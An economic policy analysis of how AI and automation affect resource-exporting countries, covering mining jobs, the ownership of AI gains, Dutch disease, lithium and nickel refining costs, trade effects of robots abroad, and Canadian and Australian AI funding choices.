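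The loss to a town depends on where the old and new workers live. At the median Australian mining wage of about US$103,000, the 200 drivers in the example together earn $20.6 million a year. If they all live near the mine and the 60 new staff work in a capital city, the town loses all of that income, while the city gains $6.2 million. If half the drivers already flew in from elsewhere, the town loses $10.3 million. Local companies could win contracts to maintain the new equipment, but McNab and colleagues warn that many lack the money and expertise.

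Aboriginal workers face a greater risk from automation because more than half of those in mining had manual or semi-skilled jobs, such as driving trucks. Many agreements over the use of Aboriginal land require mining companies to provide jobs and training, and automation can remove the jobs that companies have used to meet this requirement. The replacement jobs usually need more education and are often in distant cities.

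Retraining may also take too long. McNab and Garcia-Vasquez cite an estimate that existing workers would need seven to ten years to become automation technicians, but mines would need them within four or five. Women and older people could benefit, since office-based work with flexible shifts may attract more of them.

McNab and colleagues suggest putting some control rooms in larger towns near the mines. In the example, this would keep up to $6.2 million a year in pay in the region. That money would not replace all the lost wages, so companies or governments would also have to help create jobs outside mining.

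### Does it matter who owns the AI?

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, argues that the owners of AI will receive much of the benefit. If Australians only rent foreign tools, he says, "Productivity may rise, but national income does not necessarily follow." In his speech *The macroeconomics of AI*, he expects large AI companies to gain an increasing advantage, because more users provide more data, which improves the models. With less competition, these companies could charge more. He accepts that using foreign AI would bring some benefit, but thinks Australia could fall behind other countries.

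But an imported tool can earn its user far more than the supplier charges for it. In the earlier example, one extra percentage point of recovery was worth about $22 million a year to the copper plant. If the software costs $2 million a year, the mine keeps $20 million before tax. With 80 percent foreign ownership, a 30 percent tax and no royalty, the country keeps $8.8 million of that. The next table also includes the case where the supplier charges half of the gain. Its last column assumes that local owners keep the whole fee and leaves out the cost of developing the software.

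| Yearly software fee | Country's gain with foreign software | Country's gain with equally good local software |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $8.8 million | $10.8 million |
| $11 million | $4.8 million | $15.8 million |

Charlton's argument is therefore strong when a few suppliers can charge high prices but weak when many compete. At the lower fee, a local tool that raised recovery by only 0.8 points would leave the country with about $8.9 million, almost the same as with the better foreign tool. Development costs could easily turn that into a loss.

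Mining companies also have some bargaining power. They can write their own software, as Freeport did with its consultants at Bagdad, or keep their existing control system. A supplier can't charge more than the extra value its tool gives the mine over these alternatives. But if most exporters use the tool and the metal price falls, a mine may have to buy it just to limit its losses.

At the lower fee, who owns the mine matters more than who owns the AI. If local shareholders owned the whole mine, the country would keep all $20 million of the profit even with foreign software. That is $11.2 million more than under 80 percent foreign ownership, whereas owning the software would add only $2 million. But local buyers would have to pay for this gain, because foreign shareholders would expect a price that included the future profits.

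## Can AI help these countries refine and manufacture more at home?

AI can cut some of the costs of downstream processing, which turns raw material into refined metal, chemicals or manufactured goods. But an Australian lithium refinery would probably still have higher costs than a Chinese one even if its labor were free. More efficient mines can also make it harder for a country's factories to compete.

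### Dutch disease

In Dutch disease, a resource boom raises wages, local prices and the exchange rate, which shrinks other export industries. The name refers to the decline of Dutch manufacturing after the large Groningen gas field was discovered in 1959.

The standard model comes from *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982). It divides an economy into energy, manufacturing and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods, while local supply and demand set the price of services such as haircuts and building repairs. The model starts with a boom caused by better technology in the energy industry, so it applies directly to AI in mines and oil fields.

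The resource-movement effect begins when better technology makes each energy worker more productive, so energy companies offer higher wages and attract people from factories and services. The spending effect begins when people use their new income to buy more services, which raises the price of services and the wages of service workers. Factories have to match the higher wages, but they can't raise their prices because foreign competitors still sell at the world price.

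Suppose a factory sells goods for $100 and spends $60 on materials and $25 on wages, leaving $15 in profit. If wages rise by 10 percent, profit falls to $12.50, a drop of 17 percent. If the factory had replaced most of its workers with imported robots, and spent $10 on wages and $15 on the robots, the same wage increase would reduce its profit by only 7 percent. Automation therefore helps factories survive a boom, but this factory would employ 60 percent fewer people.

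### How AI changes the squeeze

AI in mines may reverse the resource-movement effect in the basic model. Corden and Neary show that if new technology saves enough labour, the booming industry needs fewer workers, which can help factories grow. This can happen only if a 10 percent increase in price raises the industry's output by less than 10 percent. The studies that Capliez and colleagues collected suggest that mining output usually responds this weakly. Driverless trucks, for example, free drivers for other work, but mines then compete with factories for technicians.

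The spending effect remains, but it is probably small. In the mining country with a GDP of $1 trillion, driverless haulage and better recovery would together add about $8 billion a year. If residents kept half of that and spent 60 percent of their share on services, demand for services would rise by $2.4 billion, or 0.24 percent of GDP. Mining's share of Chilean GDP rose by 6.7 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, mostly because copper prices rose. An equal rise in the mining country would be worth about $67 billion, eight times the gain from AI.

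The spending effect is smaller when foreign shareholders take their profits abroad instead of spending them on local services. It is also smaller when the government saves its extra tax revenue in foreign assets.

There is fairly good evidence from oil exporters that lasting rises in the oil price tend to reduce factory output, though less in industries with more equipment per worker. But manufacturing can decline during a boom for reasons other than Dutch disease. Corden and Neary point out that British manufacturing's share of output was already falling when North Sea oil arrived. Economists still disagree about whether abundant resources slow a country's overall growth.

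In the simplest version of the model, where only workers can change industries, factories always shrink. But if capital can move too, they are certain to shrink only when manufacturing's capital per worker lies between that of energy and that of services. Many resource exporters fit this pattern because their mines use the most equipment per worker and their services the least. If there is unemployment because wages can't fall, the energy industry can hire people without taking them from factories.

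### What it costs to refine lithium

Australia mines a lot of spodumene, a rock that contains lithium, and has tried to refine more of it into lithium hydroxide for batteries, with poor results so far. Tianqi Lithium of China (51 percent) and the Australian miner IGO (49 percent) own the refinery at Kwinana in Western Australia. It should produce 9,000 to 11,000 tonnes in the year to June 2027 at a conversion cost of A$16,000 to A$18,000 (about US$11,200 to US$12,600) a tonne, according to Quartr's *IGO (IGO) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. Conversion cost covers chemicals, utilities, labour, maintenance and site overheads, but not the spodumene, according to IGO's *FY26 Financial Results* (2026).

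Chinese refiners can process a tonne of lithium salts for $3,000 to $4,000, according to Mining Day's *Australia’s lithium dream is fading. Can tax breaks revive it?*. If these figures are in US dollars, that is roughly a third of Kwinana's cost.

The money available to pay for refining is the difference between two market prices:

conversion margin = price of lithium hydroxide – (tonnes of spodumene needed × price of spodumene)

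A refinery that recovers 85 percent of the lithium needs about 7 tonnes of standard spodumene concentrate per tonne of hydroxide. In late August 2026, the concentrate cost $2,185 a tonne and hydroxide sold for $20,000 a tonne, according to S&P Global's *Wesfarmers CEO confident of Australian lithium refinery ramp-up amid challenges* (2026). That left a margin of about $4,700 per tonne of hydroxide, enough to cover a typical Chinese plant's other costs but far below Kwinana's. A year earlier, the hydroxide price was less than half as high but the margin was about $3,600, so most of the price rise went to mine owners.

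This helps explain why the American company Albemarle idled the last production line at its Kemerton refinery, also in Western Australia, in February 2026. Its chief executive said higher lithium prices alone were "not enough" to solve the problems of Western refineries, according to *Albemarle swings to quarterly loss on charges tied to Ketjen sale*. These refineries cost $4,000 to $5,000 more per tonne to run than Chinese ones, according to MarketBeat's *Albemarle Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

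### Which costs can AI reduce?

Kwinana's largest problem is low output. One of its production lines has a design capacity of 24,000 tonnes a year, according to Barradas (2023), in *Kwinana lithium hydroxide refinery*, so the planned output is only about 40 percent of what that line should produce. The effect on cost follows from a simple formula:

conversion cost per tonne = yearly fixed costs ÷ tonnes produced + chemicals and energy per tonne

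Suppose a refinery produces 10,000 tonnes a year at a cost of $12,000 a tonne, and 70 percent of its total cost, or $84 million a year, is fixed. Doubling output would cut the cost to $7,800 a tonne. The next table splits that $7,800 into assumed amounts for each type of cost and applies assumed savings from AI. The labour figure is for 250 workers, about as many as Kemerton had, at the median Australian mining wage. The differences from China come mainly from an S&P Global analyst and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

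| Cost | Why Australia pays more than China | Cost per tonne | Saving from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and waste | It imports chemicals and pays to dispose of sodium sulphate, which Chinese refiners can sell | $2,400 | 5%, or $120 |
| Energy | China subsidises electricity for industry | $1,200 | 5%, or $60 |
| Labour | Wages are higher | $1,300 | 10%, or $130 |
| Maintenance | Few companies outside China supply specialised equipment | $1,700 | 10%, or $170 |
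| Other site costs | Smaller plants spread these costs over fewer tonnes | $1,200 | – |
| Total | | $7,800 | $480 |

AI could also help the refinery waste less lithium. Raising recovery from 85 to 87 percent would save about $350 worth of spodumene per tonne of hydroxide, bringing the total saving to $830. That would close about a fifth of the $4,300 gap with a Chinese plant that spends $3,500 per tonne, while eliminating all labour costs would close less than a third.

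But Chinese refiners can buy the same software. If AI cut their conversion costs by the same percentage and improved their recovery by as much, the gap would narrow by less than $300. An exporter gains a lasting advantage only if it uses AI better than its competitors or has a cost problem that they don't.

Getting a new plant to run properly is one such problem. In the example, doubling output saves $4,200 a tonne, five times as much as all the other improvements from AI. AI could shorten the start-up period by finding faulty instruments or unsuitable settings. But a plant may also need new equipment. Wesfarmers, an Australian company that half-owns another refinery at Kwinana, had to slow production because of odours and is installing equipment to control them. It also expects recovery to stay below the design rate until at least mid-2027.

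Automation has not been enough to make the Tianqi and IGO plant competitive. Barradas described it in 2023 as Australia's first fully automated lithium hydroxide plant. Before it opened, its owners expected it to use less energy and fewer chemicals than typical Chinese refineries, whose total conversion costs were then over $6,000 a tonne, according to Engineering News' *Australian spodumene conversion facility to add much needed capacity to the market*. But the project was poorly built and went over budget, and Chinese costs seem to have fallen a long way since then.

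The plant's owners disagree about its future. IGO's *Quarterly Report* (2026) calls it "a high cost asset with no pathway to appropriate returns", and the company's accounts for the second half of 2024 refer to a write-down of A$524.6 million on the refinery (IGO, 2026). The joint venture's chief executive says the plant is halfway to being competitive on cost, according to S&P Global's *Kwinana lithium hydroxide plant to be competitive soon* (2026). Recent figures don't show which view is right, because a planned shutdown cut output to 897 tonnes in the June quarter of 2026.

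### Building the plant

Conversion cost does not include the cost of building the refinery. The IEA estimates that refining projects outside the leading country cost 20 to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Mining Day reports that an analyst at the bank Citi puts the difference much higher for lithium, with an Australian plant costing ten times as much to build as a Chinese one.

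If a Chinese refinery costs $10,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, lasts 20 years and is financed at 8 percent interest, its construction adds about $1,000 to the cost of each tonne of hydroxide. Using the IEA's range, construction would add about $1,200 to $2,500 per tonne at an Australian plant. If the Australian plant cost ten times as much to build as the Chinese one, construction would add $10,000 per tonne, and no plausible saving from AI could offset the difference. AI may reduce the cost of engineering design, but most of the money is spent on equipment, materials and construction work.

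Even an efficient refining industry may earn little, as has happened in copper. Mines normally pay smelters a fee to treat their concentrate. According to the IEA, the benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026, the lowest ever, because China had built so much capacity that smelters had to compete for concentrate. Smelters now depend heavily on selling by-products. Smelters outside China use less than 70 percent of their capacity, compared with around 85 percent in China, so their fixed costs per tonne are at least a fifth higher if the plants are otherwise alike.

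The IEA nevertheless sees a large opportunity in Latin America, which refines only about a fifth of the main energy minerals it mines, apart from lithium. If the region refined two-thirds of its copper and all of its lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, the value generated could rise by nearly 50 percent to about $220 billion by 2035. But unless the region overcomes its higher costs, some of that refining would be profitable only with subsidies or customers willing to pay more for supplies from outside China.

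### How Indonesia attracted nickel refining

Indonesia became the world's largest nickel refiner by restricting exports, without any obvious lead in AI. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. Foreign companies that wanted Indonesian nickel then had to process the ore in the country. Chinese companies brought the money and expertise, and coal-fired power stations supplied cheap electricity.

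The policy clearly moved production. Indonesia had 37 percent of the world's nickel refining in the year covered by Breakthrough Energy's *Nickel illustrates China conundrum on critical minerals*. Its share has probably grown since, because the IEA reports that virtually all the recent growth in refined nickel came from the leading supplier.

Local ownership did not grow in the same way. Chinese companies produced more than 80 percent of Indonesia's refined nickel, according to Breakthrough Energy, and Indonesian firms held only 10 percent of the country's nickel mining.

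An export ban works partly by making ore cheaper for local smelters. Suppose the ore needed for a tonne of nickel would sell for $8,000 abroad, but mines can get only $5,000 from local smelters. The ban moves $3,000 of profit from the mines to the smelters. If foreigners own half of the mines and the tax rate is 30 percent, the country would have kept $1,950 of that profit without the ban. If foreigners own 80 percent of the smelters, which pay no tax for their first ten years, it keeps only $600 during those years. The smelters would have to provide another $1,350 in wages, local purchases and other benefits for the country to break even, and more to make up for the pollution from the smelters and their coal power.

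Few exporters could repeat this policy. Indonesia has such a large share of the world's nickel ore that smelters had few other sources. A country with 1 percent of the world's copper would mostly lose its foreign customers if it tried the same. A ban also puts a lot of income at risk when a mine is very profitable. Greenbushes, the Australian mine that supplies Kwinana, kept 73 percent of its revenue as earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the year to June 2026, according to IGO.

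### Do robots abroad take away factory work?

Resource exporters also have to consider automation in the countries they sell to. Robots could let rich countries make goods they used to import from places with lower wages. But if robots make those countries' factories more productive, the factories may buy more parts and materials from abroad.

Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, found that when rich countries had 10 percent more robots relative to their workforce in an industry, their imports from less developed countries in that industry were 6.1 percent higher and their exports to those countries were 11.8 percent higher. The extra imports were mostly parts and components.

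Companies may buy robots because of changes in trade. To isolate the effect of robots, the economists predicted each industry's use of them from the country's earlier labour costs, the share of the industry's workers whose tasks robots could do, and the number of robots worldwide. Their model suggests that people in poorer countries probably gain overall, through cheaper goods and higher demand for what they make.

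The gain may not reach every country. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) studied Mexico, where many factories assemble goods for the United States. He adapted Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of local exposure to robots. In his version, an area's exposure was high if many people there made exports in industries where American companies used many robots and relied on Mexican suppliers. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, he used the spread of robots in other countries to rule out national causes.

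Mexico had about 270,000 fewer jobs in 2015 than it would have had without robots in the United States, according to Faber. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting factories fell by similar proportions, which supports the explanation that production stayed in or returned to the United States.

Another study of Mexico, *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019), found that one more American robot per thousand workers lowered growth in exports per worker by 6.7 percent but did not affect wage employment. The loss of exports is therefore better established than the loss of 270,000 jobs. The export loss is also compatible with the positive results for rich countries as a group because, according to Faber, an earlier version of that research found no increase in imports when it looked at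 the United States alone.

The type of product a country sells seems to matter most. In *North-South Trade*, Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023) examined exports by companies in Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay in 2001 and 2007. Their estimates imply that 10 percent more robots in the same industry abroad reduced a company's exports by about 0.4 percent, while 10 percent more robots across all the industries that buy a product raised exports by about 1.7 percent. When they included companies that started or stopped exporting a product, the gain remained but the loss was no longer statistically significant. The study excludes oil, gas and coal.

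Stemmler (2019), in *Does automation lead to de-industrialization in emerging economies?*, found that robots used abroad reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil by lowering exports of finished goods, but raised mining employment by increasing exports of materials. Automation abroad can shift a country further towards producing raw materials, much like Dutch disease, even if its own mines don't change.

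These studies mostly cover robots that repeat programmed movements. AI lets robots do more varied work, such as sewing or assembling small parts, so it could threaten more of the jobs that lower-wage countries rely on. It could also increase demand for copper and other metals by making manufactured goods cheaper.

### Selling the technology itself

A country can also export what it learns from running mines and oil fields. Australian companies sell mining equipment, software and engineering services abroad, and Norway's offshore suppliers sell drilling systems, seabed equipment and specialised ships. These exports don't use up a deposit, and the companies can keep selling after the mines or oil fields at home decline.

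But a country that uses a technology early won't necessarily sell it. Australia has the largest fleet of driverless mining trucks outside China, yet the main suppliers include Caterpillar of the United States, Komatsu of Japan, and EACON and CiDi of China. Epiroc, which worked on the Roy Hill conversion, is Swedish. Much of the income from equipment sales therefore goes abroad.

The market for driverless systems is also small compared with the market for metals. Outside China, the number of driverless trucks grew by 99 in the year to July 2026. Equipping them at $1 million to $3 million each would bring suppliers about $100 million to $300 million. Chile's copper output in 2025 was worth about $54 billion. If suppliers employed one person for every $250,000 of sales, equipping the trucks would support only 400 to 1,200 jobs worldwide. Replacement systems and service contracts would add to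 both sales and jobs.

Software for processing plants could earn more. Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, so world production is around 22 million tonnes. If flotation plants produced all of it at 85 percent recovery, raising recovery by one percentage point would be worth about $2.6 billion a year at the 2025 price. Suppliers that charged a fifth of the gain would earn about $500 million a year and support around 2,000 jobs. Even if one country's companies won the whole market, their sales would equal only about 1 percent of the value of Chile's copper.

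These estimates cover just two products. Suppliers also sell drills, pumps, ships, maintenance and training, and AI could help them win orders for all of these. A company that has worked in difficult mines or deep water knows which faults matter and has records to train its software on. It still needs its customers' permission to use their data, and mining and oil companies may not want to share it with a supplier that also works for their competitors.

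If AI agents made integration cheaper, small suppliers would benefit, but mining companies could use the same agents to build their own tools, which would limit what suppliers can charge.

Sales to a national company at home are weak evidence that a technology supplier can succeed abroad. ADNOC, for example, is a part-owner of AIQ as well as its customer. Repeat orders from foreign companies that could have chosen another supplier would be better evidence. Even then, exporting technology gives only limited protection from falling commodity prices, because mining and oil companies tend to spend less on equipment when prices fall.

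## Should such a country pay for AI in industry or for building its own AI models?

Canada's AI strategy names energy and natural resources as a priority, but about three-quarters of the new money it lists goes to computing, technology companies and health. Governments usually present the choice as between adopting AI in existing industries and building "sovereign" AI, meaning data centres and foundation models under the country's own control. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems that companies can adapt to many tasks.

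### Where Canada's money goes

The strategy's other four priority sectors are health, transport, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. This table groups the main new commitments for which the Government of Canada gives an amount, in Canadian dollars.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for small and medium-sized companies | $700 million |
| Investment in Canadian AI companies and help with commercialisation | $630 million |
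| Regional programmes for AI adoption and commercialisation | $500 million |
| Health projects and health data | $400 million |
| AI safety, creative industries and digital skills for children | $130 million |
| Total | $2,360 million |

The total is close to the $2.3 billion in new federal money that Signal49 counts in *AI on the Horizon* (2026). The strategy reserves no money specifically for Canadian foundation models, although a new fund may buy shares in companies that build them. It also reserves nothing for mines or oil fields. They may benefit from the regional programmes or from a later "mission", but the first mission is in health. A smaller programme from 2025 spends $9 million on AI training for nearly 5,000 energy workers, about $1,800 each.

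The most useful programme for physical production is LIFT, a $500 million loan scheme from BDC, Canada's state-owned development bank. Companies can borrow up to $2 million for AI software and $5 million for physical AI such as robots, at 2.25 percent interest, according to The Logic. This rate is for companies that choose Canadian suppliers, according to BetaKit's *BDC’s new $500-million loan program will help smaller businesses adopt AI*. On a $5 million loan, each percentage point of interest comes to $50,000 a year, so a company may pick a Canadian tool even if a foreign one would earn it slightly more.

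Cheap loans can matter for expensive equipment. A $1 million driverless system financed over ten years costs $149,000 a year at 8 percent interest and $113,000 at 2.25 percent, which is 24 percent less. But the help is worth less than the $500 million headline figure, because companies have to repay the money. If the market rate is 8 percent, lending the full amount saves borrowers at most $29 million a year.

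LIFT is also small next to the government's target of raising AI use from 12 to 60 percent of businesses by 2034. Canada has about 1.3 million small and medium-sized employers, so meeting the target would mean more than 600,000 additional businesses using AI. LIFT aims to reach just over 1,000. Signal49 notes that LIFT's minimum of $1 million in annual sales excludes many firms, and BDC gives a threshold of $5 million for equipment and robotics.

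The $700 million for computing expands the Compute Access Fund from $300 million to $1 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*. The fund pays up to 80 percent of a company's cloud costs if the provider is Canadian-owned, and up to 50 percent for other eligible providers in Canada. At those rates, a Canadian-owned provider could charge 2.5 times as much as another eligible provider without costing the customer more, so part of the subsidy may end up as higher prices.

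The November budget promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). Banks will lend to data-centre builders only if large, reliable customers have committed to buying computing, which start-ups can't do. The government would probably group these start-ups together and guarantee their purchases. The guarantee would cost little if the start-ups pay as agreed, but taxpayers would have to pay for unneeded computers if demand is lower than expected.

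### Australia, the Emirates and Kazakhstan

Australia spends less and relies more on private investors. It had more than A$460 million in existing AI funding when it published its national plan (AI Spectrum India, *Australian government unveils national AI plan*). The May 2026 budget included A$70 million for an "AI Accelerator" (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026, *Federal Budget Backs AI With $70 Million Accelerator and Major Agency Trials*). Another A$17 million paid for four centres that help businesses adopt AI (ARM Hub, *Australia's $73B Bet on AI*). One manufacturer used ARM Hub's centre to cut project forecasting from three days to a few hours.

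The framework the Australian government announced in July mainly sets rules for data centres, which will have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. *AI in Australia's interests*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, mentions neither mining nor new spending. In The Australian Financial Review's *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), Australia's treasurer estimates the pipeline of data centre investment at $150 billion by 2030. He also wants companies to train new models in the country. But almost all existing infrastructure hosts foreign-owned AI capacity, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia’s interests*, so more data centres don't automatically give Australia more control.

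Mining gets some support through a publicly backed research centre, which IT Brief Australia describes as an effort to build Australian AI tools instead of relying on foreign suppliers. The centre's head of mining founded MaxMine, which analyses data from mine vehicles.

The United Arab Emirates pays for both industrial AI and its own models. An Abu Dhabi government institute released its first large Falcon models in 2023, and the country is building one of the world's largest AI data centre sites with American partners. The state oil company ADNOC is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for its oil and gas fields. Few exporters could copy this, because Abu Dhabi has more than a trillion dollars in sovereign wealth funds and a small population. Its data centres still depend on American chips, which need US export approval.

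Kazakhstan, a middle-income exporter of oil, uranium and metals, took a cheaper approach. Researchers at Nazarbayev University built a Kazakh language model by adapting Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets others download. This makes sense for schools and public offices, because foreign developers have little reason to perfect their models' Kazakh, but a Kazakh language model is much less useful to a uranium mine.

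### The case for applying AI

A country has a comparative advantage in the work that requires it to give up the least of other work. In *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), the Productivity Commission applied this kind of reasoning to Australia. It found that the country's short-term opportunities lie in adapting general-purpose models to local uses and deploying them, and perhaps in training models on smaller, high-quality datasets.

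Suppose a country has 1,000 AI engineers. They could build a general model that local companies would otherwise rent from abroad for $150 million a year, or they could adapt foreign models to mines and farms and add $400 million a year to the economy. If they adapt foreign models, the country can pay the rent and still be $250 million a year better off than if they had built its own.

The cost of competing with the leading AI developers strengthens the argument. Charlton, the Australian assistant minister, says world-leading foundation models require "hundreds of billions of dollars in compute". Even $200 billion would be about 7 percent of Australia's annual GDP, or two-thirds of what its mining industry produces in a year. In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, Productivity Commission member King (2026) rejects an "expensive, duplicative Aussie-AI model" and prefers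 supply agreements with allies.

Lee Hickin, who heads Australia's National AI Centre, wants Australia to apply AI in industries where it has data and knowledge that no other country has, such as mining, according to SmartCompany's *Lee Hickin on Why Australia’s AI Edge Isn’t What You Think* (2026). The article adds that mining companies hold decades of geological surveys and operating records. MaxMine, for example, trained its software on more than 14 million hours of labelled data to recognise when trucks load and dump, according to InvestMETS's *MaxMine founder becomes mining lead at AI centre*. The company claims more accurate production records and less work for site staff, but gives no figures.

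Such data are less of a national asset than they seem. Companies own them, and SmartCompany notes that large incumbents hold the most valuable records while start-ups struggle to get them. Many of the largest miners are multinationals, which can use their Australian data to train software in any country. The data may also be of limited use elsewhere because ore differs between deposits.

### The case for domestic models and computing

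The comparative-advantage argument depends on foreign models staying available at a reasonable price. In 2026, the US government moved to limit access to the most advanced models, and even King says this raised questions of trade, security and resilience for Australia. The Government of Canada warns that dependence on foreign models, especially in government and defence, can give other countries leverage.

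How much a country should pay to protect itself against losing access to foreign models depends on the likely loss. Suppose these models add 1 percent to the output of the mining country with a GDP of $1 trillion. Losing them for three months would cost $2.5 billion. If the chance of such an interruption is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, far too little to justify building a world-class domestic model. At 20 percent, it would be $500 million a year. Nobody knows the probability, and a longer interruption would cost more.

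A country can protect itself against losing access to foreign AI more cheaply than by building its own models. It can keep copies of downloadable models, which no supplier can withdraw, and enough computers to run them. These models may be weaker than the best foreign ones, but they only have to reduce the damage if access is cut off. Canada's strategy also supports this option, because companies can run open models on their own premises.

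A mine is less exposed to losing access to foreign AI than an office that relies on a chatbot. The prediction model at the Bagdad mine consisted of thousands of decision trees, which an ordinary server can run on site. An interruption would mainly affect engineers who use AI agents to write code or search documents. A dispute could still stop updates to foreign truck software, but a domestic language model would not prevent that.

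Domestic models could also improve a country's bargaining position. If its companies spend $5 billion a year on foreign AI and a domestic alternative makes suppliers cut prices by 10 percent, they save $500 million a year. The alternative has to be good enough that customers would switch to it. Competition between foreign suppliers and free downloadable models already puts some pressure on prices, so a domestic model may add little.

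The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argues that a country has to build the capacity to absorb new technology before it can benefit from it. It wants public computing, trusted datasets and research programmes alongside targeted support for industries such as mining. Industry minister Tim Ayres likewise told a 2026 conference that Australia should be a "maker of technology", not only a taker (CEDA, 2026).

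People who learn to train large models can later work in other industries, and their former employer can't charge for what they learned. This is a good reason for public support of universities and research computing. But training language models doesn't teach people about flotation, the process that separates minerals from ore. If the aim is higher productivity in mines, joint projects with processing plants teach more of the relevant skills.

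### Did Australian mining need the government?

Government spending on either option raises productivity only if it changes what companies do. Howell argues that Australian mining became a world leader in AI with "neither government strategy nor funding". She writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

The history of large-scale automation mostly supports Howell. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008, long before Australia had an AI strategy, and later spent $940 million on its driverless railway. But some of her numbers are doubtful. She counts 900 trucks controlled from Perth by 2014, but all of Australia had only 975 driverless trucks in May 2023. She may have included ordinary trucks that carried sensors.

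Her claim about funding goes too far, because the public paid for some of the research. The University of Sydney's field robotics group received public grants before Rio Tinto began funding a mine automation centre there in 2007. CSIRO, the national science agency, developed a way to steer the machines that cut coal along long underground faces, where satellite signals don't reach. Most Australian mines of this type now use it. Coal companies helped pay for that work through a levy on each tonne they sell, so no company can benefit from the results without contributing.

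Mines also hire engineers from public universities, and their trucks navigate by GPS, which the US government built. In Chile, state-owned Codelco was one of the first companies to run driverless trucks commercially, also in 2008. These examples don't show how long automation would have been delayed without public help. Rio Tinto could have hired foreign researchers, and the trucks came from Japanese and American manufacturers. This record is better evidence for public spending on research and training than for grants for large miners to buy equipment.

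### The cost of paying for what would happen anyway

Economists call the extra activity that a subsidy causes its additionality. The cost of each extra project is:

public cost per extra project = subsidy per project ÷ (1 – share of projects that would go ahead anyway)

For a subsidy of $1 million per project, the result is:

| Share that would go ahead anyway | Public cost per extra project |
|---|---|
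| 20% | $1.25 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 90% | $10 million |

Large miners probably belong near the bottom of the table. In the earlier example, software that raised copper recovery by one percentage point earned a plant $22 million a year and cost $2 million. A company that expects that return doesn't need a grant to buy the software. If foreigners own 80 percent of the mine and the tax rate is 30 percent, $560,000 of a $1 million grant for a project that would have happened anyway would also go abroad.

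Canada's national adoption target has the same problem, because reaching it would not by itself show that the government's strategy had worked. According to Statistics Canada, the share of businesses using AI rose from 6.1 percent in 2024 to 19.2 percent in 2026. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will pass the 60 percent target in 2032, two years before the deadline, though growth may slow as the easiest cases run out. Australia's Productivity Commission told a Senate inquiry that much AI adoption was likely without government intervention, although it still saw a role for government in laying the foundations for digitisation.

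### What evaluations of subsidies have found

Good evaluations of AI subsidies don't yet exist, but economists have studied similar support for machinery. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) examined British grants for companies that invested in poorer areas. European rules periodically changed which areas qualified, so the economists could compare places that gained or lost access for reasons unrelated to their recent performance. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points of a project's cost increased an area's manufacturing employment by about 10 percent. Small companies accounted for the whole increase. Large ones took the grants without expanding, and multifactor productivity did not rise in either group.

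Tax breaks follow a similar pattern. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied American rules that let companies deduct equipment costs sooner. Investment by small companies responded almost twice as strongly as investment by large ones. Canada's strategy also counts on faster tax deductions to encourage investment.

A Finnish programme is a closer parallel to industrial AI because it subsidised advanced equipment such as robots and computer-controlled cutting machines. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, compared manufacturers that received the money with similar ones whose applications failed. The subsidised companies invested more and hired more people, often to make new products, and the mix of skills in their workforce did not change.

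These studies all provide evidence that subsidies can change what small companies do. They provide much less evidence that subsidies raise productivity, which is what governments hope AI will do. More investment and employment can still be worth having in a town that has lost mining jobs.

Subsidies for AI also carry a risk because they most influence companies that would otherwise not have adopted it, and in the American factory data marginal adopters suffered the largest losses. The comparison is imperfect, since those plants differed from others in their expertise, not in their access to subsidies. But if a programme is judged by its number of new users, a badly prepared plant will count as a success even if its output falls. The Government of Canada reports that 78 percent of companies without AI don't see how it would benefit their products or services. It calls this a "translation problem",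 though some of those companies may be right that AI wouldn't help them.

The figures that lenders and governments cite are also weaker evidence of AI's benefits than they look. BDC, citing Signal49, says that smaller companies with AI are 24 percent more productive than those without. Statistics Canada's study of companies of all sizes found a smaller gap, most of which disappeared after adjusting for other differences between the companies. The strategy also says that more than 200 industrial AI projects by Maya HTT, a Quebec company, raised production-line throughput by an average of 17 percent, but it doesn't describe any comparison with similar lines that did not use AI.

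### Different support for different companies

A large miner has capital, engineers and its own data, but it often lacks reliable evidence of what an AI system will do, because suppliers publish their successes and competitors keep their results private. A government could pay for independent trials that switch a system on and off, and publish the findings. A trial that takes five engineers six months might cost $400,000. If the results led a single plant to adopt a system one year sooner, and that system earned $20 million a year after costs, the gain would be 50 times the cost of the trial. A trial that found no gain would also be useful, since suppliers have little reason to publish such results.

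Governments can also ask for data in return for the right to mine, as North Dakota does with oil wells. Similar rules requiring mines to report ore types, plant settings and recovery would help small software suppliers, which now have to persuade each mine to share its records. Miners would object that the data are commercially sensitive. A copper producer loses little when one competitor becomes more efficient, since both sell at the world price, but disclosure could reveal its costs to buyers and suppliers.

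Small suppliers have a stronger claim to financial help. A company with 20 employees can't easily spend a year adapting software before its first sale, and banks are reluctant to lend against code and data. The company also needs a mine willing to be its first customer. The government could pay part of the cost of a first installation if the mine pays the rest and allows an independent test. Requiring the mine to contribute would help filter out products that nobody wants.

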